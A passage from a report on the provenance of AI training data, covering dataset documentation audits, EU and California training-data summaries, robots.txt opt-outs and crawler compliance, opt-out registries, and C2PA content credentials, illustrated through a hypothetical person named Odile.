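Odile's practice site is in French, belongs to a small business and was online in early 2026, so she can tell from this entry that her page may be in the dataset. She can't tell whether it is, because no field describes individual pages. An entry with a warning about sensitive data would not help her much either. The datasheet for CommonPool, a huge public image dataset, has one, but it is general and does not identify anyone. The licence field is also easy to misread. It gives the terms on which the laboratory shares its compilation, and does not show that the people who wrote the 40 million pages agreed to anything, let alone the people they wrote about.

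Many builders leave out even the general facts. Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers that introduced datasets and found that, on average, a paper had enough information to fill in 19.2 of the 30 fields. Over 99% of the papers included a name, a description and a creator, but fewer than a quarter included the period of collection, which Odile would need to work out whether her page existed at the time. Human annotators checked the results for only 102 of the papers, and a language model alone labelled the other 500. The annotators disagreed about who a dataset's publisher was, with some naming the hosting site and others the conference or the authors' employer.

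These were mostly popular datasets, and obscure ones are probably documented less well. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues' analysis of 7,433 dataset cards, in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Rules may improve documentation for the most prominent datasets. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required a Croissant file with Responsible AI fields for every dataset submitted in 2026.

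### Audits of licences and sources

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, made the first large attempt to find out how often completed fields in dataset documentation are wrong. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the group audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. Annotators gathered licence information from GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data and not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the results into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial, academic only, and unspecified.

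The audit's headline figures are over 70% of licences missing and over 50% wrong, but the detailed counts vary more by site. The table's last column is calculated from those counts and covers only datasets for which the site had a licence.

| Site | No licence given | Category differed from the audit's |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 54% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 14% |

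An error rate of one half therefore applies to Hugging Face but not to the other two. In more than half of the Hugging Face errors, the site listed a licence for a dataset whose creators had never given one, as far as the annotators could tell. Mahari and colleagues suspected that uploaders had often mistaken a licence on the code for a licence on the data. In most of the remaining errors, the listed licence was more permissive than the creators' own terms.

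Manual tracing reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to 31%, so more than half of the missing licence information existed somewhere but had been lost before it reached the hosting site. The annotators also read about 500 papers to trace the text's original sources. Information about sources is often lost when people repeatedly merge and repackage datasets. For 7% of datasets, the annotators could establish only that the text came from undisclosed web pages.

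*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the group's second audit, covered 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024, of which 3,717 were text, 95 speech and 104 video. It compared each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with no licence documentation | 19% | 14% | 36% |
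| Content under a non-commercial dataset licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

The gap between the last two rows is large, but in the third row a dataset counts as restricted if even one of its sources is. Many of the restrictions on text come from OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to build competitors and have little to do with the wishes of people who write web pages. The speech and video figures are closer to the concerns of individuals. YouTube supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video, and its terms prohibit crawling by outsiders. A person in the background of someone else's video is in the same position as Odile in the wedding photo, and the audit did not look for such people.

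Both audits are now dated, since they examined datasets from April 2024 or earlier. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) used data from August 2025 to examine 1,015 Hugging Face datasets labelled with one of three popular permissive licences. These licences let anyone reuse the data if they include the licence text and copyright notice. The text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both text and notice. Among models trained on the datasets that complied, 28% kept the dataset's notice. This failing differs from the one the first audit found, because a missing file does not prove that the licence label is wrong. But the notice names the rights holder, and without it, someone who wants to object to the dataset may not know whom to contact.

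A person who starts from a model usually can't trace it to its dataset's documentation. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in their metadata, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data was also among the subjects large commercial developers disclosed least about.

### Compulsory summaries in Europe and California

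Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary's stated purpose is to help people with legitimate interests exercise and enforce their rights. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, wrote the template for the summaries. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the office could not take enforcement action until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

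The template is a six-page form that asks for general information about the model and then for its data sources by category: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. It also asks how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. A developer that ran a crawler must give the crawler's name, purpose, behaviour and period of collection, and list the most relevant domains, though individual URLs are optional. From the start, it was unclear which domains belong on the list, and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about a requirement to cover the "top 10 percent". The campaign group Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the office settled for broad ranges.

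If a developer completed the form perfectly, Odile might find the regional newspaper on the list of domains and infer that the car park article may be in the training data. Her own site would almost certainly be too small to appear. The list also covers only crawlers that the developer ran or had someone run for it. A developer that downloads a Common Crawl archive instead can enter it as a public dataset and need not list any of the sites inside.

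California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law specifies 12 topics for disclosure, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works or people. A web-scale dataset almost certainly includes personal information, so confirmation that it does gives Odile no new information. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material and data from partners, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection.

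### Scores for the published summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the European summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 questions, each scored 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for an insufficient one. They weighted the questions from 1 to 25 by importance, giving the maximum to those about the list of crawled domains, according to the lab's *Methodology*. One person scores each summary and another checks the result. Each summary gets one grade for transparency, meaning whether the information is clear and complete, and another for usefulness, meaning whether readers can find, understand and act on it.

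In January 2026 the lab found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. All six have since published at least one. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that in its view should have had one, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The grades for the 64 it had assessed are in AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*:

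| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Some of the best-known developers scored particularly badly for the usefulness of their web data entries. The table gives the lab's scores as percentages.

| Model and developer | Scraped data: transparency | Scraped data: usefulness | Public datasets: usefulness |
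|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 (Pleias) | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 73 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 69 | 24 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55 | 24 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 40 | 39 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 | 0 | 44 |

The question weights explain much of the middle column. The usefulness score for scraped data comes from six questions worth 103 points in total. Two of them, on whether readers can easily open and read the list of domains, are together worth 50, so a summary with no list can score at most 51%. Of the 51 summaries with this score, 47 got 51% or less. The other four (Pleias 1.0, Apertus 1.5, Adobe Firefly and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family) got 100%.

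This fits the lab's August report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl but not which version. If an individual such as Odile knew the version, she could look up her own site in the archive's index and ask the developer about a specific page. The lab also objected to wording such as "may use" in descriptions of filtering, which leaves it unclear whether the developer did any filtering.

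Developers can fix some of these faults quickly. In early August, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* gave the model of the same name 2% for transparency and 0% for usefulness on scraped data, because the summary declared the use of crawlers without giving details. By December the scores were 80% and 100%, presumably because the Swiss AI Initiative had filled in the missing fields.

The scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not whether the answers are true. The lab has no access to the training data, so it assumes an entry is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and the lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory. A high overall grade can also be easier to get with simpler data. Bria AI, for example, scored well, but it trains only on licensed material and has little to disclose. These limitations don't excuse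 the low scores for scraped data, because the weighting doesn't change whether a list is missing.

The AI Office can demand information from developers that the public does not see. It sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The lab reports that the office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

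### Why developers disclose so little

Developers most often defend brief summaries by saying that they protect trade secrets. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4, and Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes this industry-wide change to growing competition. xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 in court as compelled speech and an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets, and says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the disclosure duty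 still applies.

The argument is stronger for some details than others. A ranked list of domains could well show a competitor which sites a developer considers worth crawling. The version number of a Common Crawl archive is much less sensitive, because every competitor can download the same archive.

Fear of lawsuits is probably at least as important, though companies have less reason to admit it. Mahari and colleagues thought that closer copyright scrutiny had already discouraged developers from naming their sources by 2023, and the AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned a data source then at issue in litigation over AI training. Being vague to avoid lawsuits conflicts with the purpose of the AI Act, which requires summaries so that people can enforce their rights, but the fear explains why few companies want to go first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* described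 the major developers as playing a game of chicken, each waiting for another to publish a fully compliant summary. A developer that lists its sources when its rivals do not may face claims that they avoid, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to solve the problem, but enforcing the requirement equally against all developers might.

Cost is the weakest of the three reasons, at least for a developer that kept its URLs. Mahari and colleagues accept that attributing sources properly takes effort at the scale of modern collections, and a company that has lost track of its sources may be unable to reconstruct the list however much it spends. But counting the domains in a stored list of URLs is a routine computation. Some of the highest grades went to Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative, which have far less money than OpenAI or Google. Language models can also draft some of the documentation.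 In the CroissantMiner study, human annotators judged 83% of a model's draft entries fully correct, though the model only had to extract facts that the builders had already put in a paper.

More detail would not necessarily help the public. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes a disclosure effective. A list of a million domains would be useful to a newspaper's lawyers, but Odile would learn more from a form on the developer's website where she could enter a page's web address and find out whether the dataset contained it. Such a form would also reveal less to rivals than a public list, provided the developer limited searches so that they could not reconstruct the list.

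## Website opt-outs and opt-out registries

An opt-out is meant to keep someone's data out of training from the start, whereas disclosure and deletion come after a developer has collected it. Website operators can publish an opt-out signal for crawlers to read. People who do not run the site where their data appears may be able to use an opt-out registry, a central list of works, accounts or sites that developers check before training.

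Nearly all opt-out signals are in robots.txt, a plain text file that an operator places at the top level of a website. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet, turned it into a formal standard in 2022. A crawler is supposed to read the file before it fetches anything else. Odile might write three lines for her practice's website:

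```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /contact
```

The first line names GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. The second is a request not to fetch any page, since every address on the site begins with a slash. The third exempts the contact page, because the longest matching rule applies. Crawlers that the file does not name may fetch everything, including Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Odile could replace "GPTBot" with an asterisk, which covers all crawlers, but she would then also exclude the search engines patients use to find her.

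A robots.txt file is only a request. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's warning that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". A website operator who wants to enforce the rules needs a firewall or a service such as Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors.

Traditional robots.txt rules also cover only whether a crawler may fetch a page, not how the page may be used afterwards. If Odile blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, her pages can end up in a Common Crawl archive, and OpenAI can train on them without its own crawler visiting her site. In 2025, Cloudflare introduced a partial remedy that lets site owners add a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to specify what anyone may do with a page after fetching it. Other signals, such as content credentials, are embedded in an image or video file.

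In the EU, copyright law gives opt-outs some legal force (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). A 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use in an appropriate manner, for instance by machine-readable means. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. Courts have not settled what counts as appropriate. An appeals court in Budapest treated robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about search indexing, while a court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive's exception applies to training a language model, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

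These reservations belong to copyright holders. The GDPR also lets data subjects object by automated means, but robots.txt is a poor fit because its rules apply to a site rather than a person, and they do not include anyone's name or the personal grounds that Article 21 requires.

### The shared training signal of October 2026

Operators have long complained that they must name every crawler they want to exclude, including those of companies they have never heard of. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal to the IETF that would make this unnecessary. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt and puts a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go:

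```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

With these two lines, a site operator asks every participating company not to train on anything from the site. The operator can add exceptions for particular pages in the usual way. Because the grammar is unchanged, many existing crawlers could read the signal with little modification. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, considers this the signal's main advantage.

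Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced support, but on different schedules. The table draws on *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the trade publication Digiday. For Microsoft, it also draws on Cooper.

| Company | When it will honour the signal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rolling out in November 2026 |
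| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |
| Google | 2027 |
| Microsoft | By 2027 |
| Meta | No commitment |

The signal is not a standard. The IETF's working group on AI preferences, which has existed for nearly two years, has adopted two other drafts. One defines categories of use such as "AI training", and the other describes how to state a preference about them in robots.txt. Adoption means the participants roughly agree to pursue a draft, not that they have finished it. Kelley's document borrows the definition of training from the first draft and overlaps with the second, but the group has not adopted it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and over 1,000 arrive each year. Cooper thinks the lack of formal status may not matter much, because a signal that the four largest search and AI companies honour could become the standard in practice.

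The opt-out covers less than the publicity suggested. It has no separate setting for search and does not apply when a chatbot retrieves a page to answer a question. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will honour the opt-out for "foundational generative AI training", a phrase that may not include every later stage of training. The company will also keep its existing crawler controls.

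Abu-Fadel reports two further objections from publishers' representatives. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition on publishing standards, reads the draft as permitting training unless a site opts out. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the signal "window dressing", because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister's objection is more serious, because the signal adds convenience but hardly any protection if a company reads it only when its own crawler visits. To honour the signal for all its training data, the company would need to know which website each document came from, whoever collected it.

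### How many sites opt out, and who decides

In October 2026, Lawenda carried out one of the largest recent counts of website opt-outs from AI training. He searched the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded, 3.4 million of which responded, for machine-readable or written opt-outs. The share of sites with one ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied on robots.txt, including Content-Signal lines. Opt-outs in terms of service were extremely rare.

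A list of sites taken from Common Crawl leaves out many of the sites that refuse its crawler. To measure the effect, Lawenda also drew 10,000 random domains from the official Slovak register. The rate was 4.30% in that sample, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The true rates for the other countries are probably also higher than measured, but only Slovakia publishes a register that would allow this check.

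Popular sites opt out far more often than others. In the five countries, sites on a widely used popularity ranking were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest, and 31% of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out. Lawenda also cites earlier work in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Opt-outs therefore remove more good text than one would expect from their number. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of tokens covered by restrictions on AI crawlers grew between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost nothing to over 5% in several training collections, and to over a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

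Young software companies have the opposite incentive, because they want AI systems to mention them. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, read the robots.txt rules of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026. Only 18 (3.2%) blocked a crawler that collects training data, and 82% did not name any AI crawler.

Lawenda's most important finding is that the default settings of website platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one. He identified these opt-outs by comparing each file with the companies' templates. Nearly all of them came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Without its template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. In the other three countries, defaults produced between 15% and 20% of opt-outs.

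These signals are hard to interpret as individual decisions because platforms often set them by default. Shoptet's default allows search and refuses AI training, and about 60% of its Czech shops have that setting. Lawenda examined archived copies of 25 shops and found that 23 had gained the line with these preferences between mid-August and mid-September 2026, probably because of a single software update. IdoSell, a Polish platform, also blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant objects, and 95% of its shops have the block. Where owners have to switch an opt-out on, as with Cloudflare's managed robots.txt or a setting on the website builder Squarespace, at most 2.1% have done so. Lawenda calls a signal set by a platform "delegated consent".

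Shoptet's update also shows why a developer should record the date of each visit. A crawler that copied one of these shops on 10 August might have found no opt-out. Five weeks later it would have found one, though the owner had done nothing in between.

### Do crawlers comply?

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports the most controlled test so far of how crawlers respond to robots.txt. The researchers made the file on a busy university website stricter every two weeks in early 2025. One version allowed most crawlers into only one section of the site, and the last barred them from the whole site. The researchers exempted eight search and archive crawlers. The table gives the share of each crawler's requests that complied. Requests for robots.txt always count as compliant, so 100% in the last column means that the crawler fetched only that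 file.

| Crawler | Company promised to comply | One section allowed | Nothing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

Crawlers that collect AI training data complied with the full robots.txt ban in 77% of their requests, weighted by traffic. Headless browsers, which load pages without a screen and often belong to scrapers that do not identify themselves, complied in 1%. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers in this part of the test never fetched robots.txt.

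The results come from one site and are nearly two years old. Some violations may also come from impostors, since any scraper can identify itself as another crawler, and Kim and colleagues found signs of this. Still, the difference between ClaudeBot and Bytespider is too large to be chance, and it suggests that robots.txt works well against companies that choose to respect it and hardly at all against others.

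Abu-Fadel reports that ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic, counted about a billion requests from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI over 30 days in autumn 2026, and that only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. This low share does not mean the crawlers ignored the file. If a crawler reads robots.txt once a day and then fetches a thousand permitted pages, it complies with the file even though only about 0.1% of its requests are for it.

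Server logs can show Odile that GPTBot did not visit her page, but even a better experiment could not use them to show whether OpenAI obtained the page from an archive, a data supplier or the broker that copied her profile. To exclude such copies, somebody has to apply the opt-out to the dataset itself.

### Retroactive opt-out in Apertus

Most web datasets combine crawls from many years, and a site's opt-out may be much newer than the copies of its pages. An operator who blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may have ten years of pages in the archives, collected when few people had thought about refusing. A retroactive opt-out applies the site's current rule to those older copies.

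The developers of Apertus, an open language model from three Swiss public institutions, did this on a large scale. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus v1 Technical Report*, describe the procedure:

1. They ranked domains by how much text each had contributed to FineWeb, which is English, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages.
2. They took the top million domains from each ranking and downloaded every robots.txt file they could still reach in January 2025.
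3. They checked each file for rules against any of about a dozen AI crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, or against all crawlers.
4. If a rule blocked even one of these, they deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

The filter cut FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English text chosen for educational quality, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion (about 8%), and the multilingual FineWeb-2 from 47 trillion to 45 trillion (about 4%). The team trained the finished model on 15 trillion tokens, so enough data remained after filtering.

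Counting a block on any AI crawler as an opt-out made a considerable difference. Rules against CCBot, the crawler that collected the pages, covered about 64% of the removed English documents by the team's count. A developer that honoured only those rules would have kept the other third. The team's choice is generous to site owners, and sensible, because a newspaper that blocks GPTBot probably doesn't want other developers to train on its articles either.

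The procedure protects small sites less. The team treated content as usable if it could not obtain a robots.txt file, and it did not request files from domains outside the two lists. Odile's practice site has a handful of pages and would almost certainly have fallen outside the top million. The team would then not have read her opt-out, which would have had no effect unless she had already blocked Common Crawl's crawler when it visited. Sites that have closed cannot opt out, and the rule can also misfire when a domain changes hands, because the new owner's preference then applies to the previous owner's writing.

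The team's second model, which can also process images and audio, shows how much depends on these unread files. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, considered two ways of filtering MINT-1T, a huge public collection of web documents with images:

| Rule | What it keeps | Share of MINT-1T removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | Everything except content from domains known to have opted out | About 2% |
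| Strict allow-list | Only content from domains in the team's robots.txt database | About 96% |

The team used the exclusion rule. Roughly 94% of the collection came from domains that were missing from the database, so the share from sites that objected lies somewhere between the 2% and 96% that the two rules give. Judging by Lawenda's rates, some of the missing sites had probably opted out, but most probably had not. A provenance record with separate values for "no signal found" and "not checked" would make this uncertainty visible. The developer could then reduce it by downloading more robots.txt files, which is a large job but simpler than asking millions of owners for permission.

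Even this was impossible for other image datasets, because some kept only the address of the server that hosted the image and others only the name of an earlier dataset. A photograph in a newspaper article often sits on a hosting company's server under a different domain, and the host's robots.txt does not reflect the newspaper's wishes. The team recorded opt-out filtering as "not technically available" for these datasets, rather than treating the host as the owner, and relied on whatever filtering their publishers had done. Developers can therefore apply an opt-out retroactively only if the data still includes the address of the page where the content appeared.

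### Opt-out registries

A website opt-out signal doesn't help people whose work or data appears on someone else's site. Opt-out registries are meant to help them. How well a registry works depends mainly on whether it matches web addresses, usernames, file contents, or people's names or faces.

The best-known registry, Spawning's Do Not Train list, identifies works by their web addresses. In 2022 Spawning, a start-up, opened Have I Been Trained, a site where artists could search for their pictures in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image addresses and captions, and mark those they wanted left out. Stability AI agreed to respect the Do Not Train list when training its image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and in March 2023 Spawning put the number of registered works at 80 million. That is impressive uptake for a voluntary scheme, but the figure is for works, not artists, and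 platforms can register works in bulk. Artists also have to find and register each copy of a picture that someone has posted at another address.

Common Crawl also keeps an opt-out registry, which lists websites whose owners have asked to be left out. Developers who download the archives can easily filter them by domain, but this helps only people who control a whole site.

Usernames are a better basis for opt-outs where people publish through accounts. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built The Stack, a large public dataset of source code from GitHub. Its tool "Am I in The Stack?" let programmers enter their GitHub username and see which of their repositories, or code projects, the dataset contained. Programmers could ask for these to be removed by opening a request on GitHub from the same account, which also proved who was asking. BigCode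 then left the repositories out of the next version. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91 users and organisations had asked for removal by the deadline in November 2023, and that the team removed 1,561 repositories and 22,066 files.

This worked because GitHub puts the owner's username in every repository's address, so BigCode had a usable provenance record from the start. Apertus's developers did not have to process the opt-out requests again, because they trained it on code derived from version 1.2 of The Stack, from which BigCode had already removed the opted-out files. But the username identifies only the repository's owner, so a programmer's code stays in the dataset if someone else has copied it into their own repository. The small number of requests is also hard to interpret, because many programmers may not have minded and many others had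 probably never heard of The Stack.

A registry could avoid the problem of copies by storing a hash of the content. An ordinary hash stops matching when someone resizes a picture, so a registry would need perceptual hashes, which give similar values for images that look alike. The Apertus team used these to remove duplicates, but different pages of text with the same layout can have the same hash. The method deleted valid examples in early runs, so Xu and colleagues switched it off for later collections of documents. In a registry, the same fault could cause one person's opt-out to remove another person's work.

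Identity registries are meant to protect people rather than works. Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness* describes a recent example, the Human Consent Registry, a free service that lets people set terms for how AI uses their name, image and likeness. Enforcing such terms in a training dataset would be awkward. Many people share names, so a developer that filtered out every page mentioning a common name would lose a lot of text about other people. To find someone's face, the developer would have to run facial recognition on all its images and compare the results with a database of registrants' faces. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, so this process could easily be more intrusive than the training it was meant to prevent. Moerel's objection to rejection lists also applies to identity registries.

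The EU has discussed a public registry, but only for copyright. In 2025 Axel Voss, then preparing the European Parliament's report on copyright and generative AI, proposed a central register at the EU's intellectual property office. A register run by a public body might last longer than one run by a start-up, and it might be easier to make developers consult it. The European Commission has focused instead on opt-out signals. It held a consultation on opt-out protocols from December 2025 to January 2026, but had not published a list of recognised ones by October, according to Lawenda.

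Some developers run their own opt-out channels. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on the language model of the same name, gives an email address for people who think the developers used their copyrighted data. The developers promise to exclude the data from future versions of the model, but make no such promise about the current one. Anyone who wanted to opt out everywhere this way would have to write to every developer.

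### Opt-outs for Odile's five items

Odile depends on the operator or a registry for the four sites she does not run, and each registry requires information she may not have.

| Item | Who can set a site signal | What a registry would have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Her own site | Odile | Her domain |
| Forum account | The forum's owner | "saltmarsh9", if the dataset keeps usernames |
| Wedding photo | The photo-sharing company | The image's address, a perceptual hash or her face |
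| News article | The newspaper | The article's address or her name |
| Broker's profile | The broker | The profile's address or her name |

A username registry for forums would suit Odile's second item, but The Stack's process covered only GitHub. A forum registry would also fail if a developer had followed the CNIL's suggestion and replaced usernames with random pseudonyms. For the photo, she could ask her friend for the file and register a hash of it, if the registry accepted requests from people in pictures as well as from photographers. Registries built for artists have little reason to do so. If she could remove the newspaper's article from training data by entering its address, politicians could remove coverage they disliked in the same way.

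Someone who has never seen a data broker's profile of her cannot register its web address with an opt-out registry. The broker has no reason to opt out for her, and its copy of her text can enter a dataset even if she blocks every AI crawler from her own site.

### Are opt-outs a form of consent?

Under European data protection law, the absence of an opt-out is not consent. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, so silence or inactivity does not qualify. If Odile publishes a page without an opt-out, a developer that trains on it needs another legal ground, usually legitimate interest. An opt-out is closer to an objection, and its absence is weak evidence of what anyone wants. Lawenda's results show that most site owners keep whatever their platform has chosen, which makes that evidence weaker still.

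*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes the broader case against opt-outs, mainly on behalf of rights holders. Copies of a work are spread across the internet, and nobody can opt every copy out of every AI system. An opt-out comes too late once a developer has trained on the work. It is also too late for models trained on the first model's output, where nobody can trace the original. Opting out is also a crude choice between permitting all future uses and giving up the benefits of AI. Refusing can hurt a site commercially as well. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare as saying that small sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. Separate settings for search and training should ease that dilemma, but only if developers respect them.

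The best argument for opt-outs is that the obvious alternative would exclude nearly everything. Under a strict allow-list, Apertus would have lost 96% of MINT-1T, even though the list required only that the team had looked at a domain's robots.txt, not that the owner had agreed. A true opt-in rule would probably remove even more, even if most people didn't object, because most would never receive the question or would ignore it. The remaining data would come disproportionately from organisations with licensing departments, and small languages could be affected most. By comparison, Apertus lost between 4% and 8% of its tokens by respecting the opt-outs of the sites it checked.

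Default opt-outs are poor evidence of an individual's choice, but they protect people who would never have found the setting. A Czech shop owner who doesn't know what a crawler is now has an opt-out by default and can change it. An equally uninformed owner in Germany, where no platform of comparable reach opts its sites out by default, has no such protection.

Opt-outs are therefore a reasonable way for site operators to refuse, if developers check every domain they use and apply the result to old copies. They are a poor substitute for consent from data subjects. A better signal or wider adoption would help Odile little, because the forum, the photo site, the newspaper and the broker would still decide.

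## Content credentials attached to files

Content credentials are signed information, stored inside a file, about where the file came from and how it has changed. They travel with a picture when someone copies it from a website, unlike the site's robots.txt file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the format. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began the work in 2021, and the coalition now lists hundreds of members. Leica released the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

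A content credential is a provenance record for a single file. It comes from the person or device that made the file, unlike a crawl log, which comes from the developer that collected the file.

### How a manifest works

Suppose Odile's friend took the wedding photo with a phone that supports the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the finished record a manifest. The phone's software builds it in four steps:

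1. It writes a series of statements, called assertions. These might give the phone's model and include a thumbnail of the picture. Every manifest must include a hash of the file, as *Content ARCs* (2025) explains. It must also record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide to the free software that the group maintains for the standard.
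2. It lists the assertions in a single document, called the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate, of the same kind that secure websites use, shows who holds the key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature together and embeds them in the image file.

Anyone can then check the photo with a validator, which is software that confirms that the signature is genuine and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It also recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If someone has brightened the picture or cropped out a guest, the hashes will differ. Editing software that supports the standard therefore writes a new manifest and can keep the old one as an "ingredient", which preserves the photo's history.

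A valid signature does not prove that the assertions are true. It is meant to show only that nobody has tampered with the record, and even that guarantee has gaps. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can replace a manifest's timestamp without detection. They also describe a user who got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

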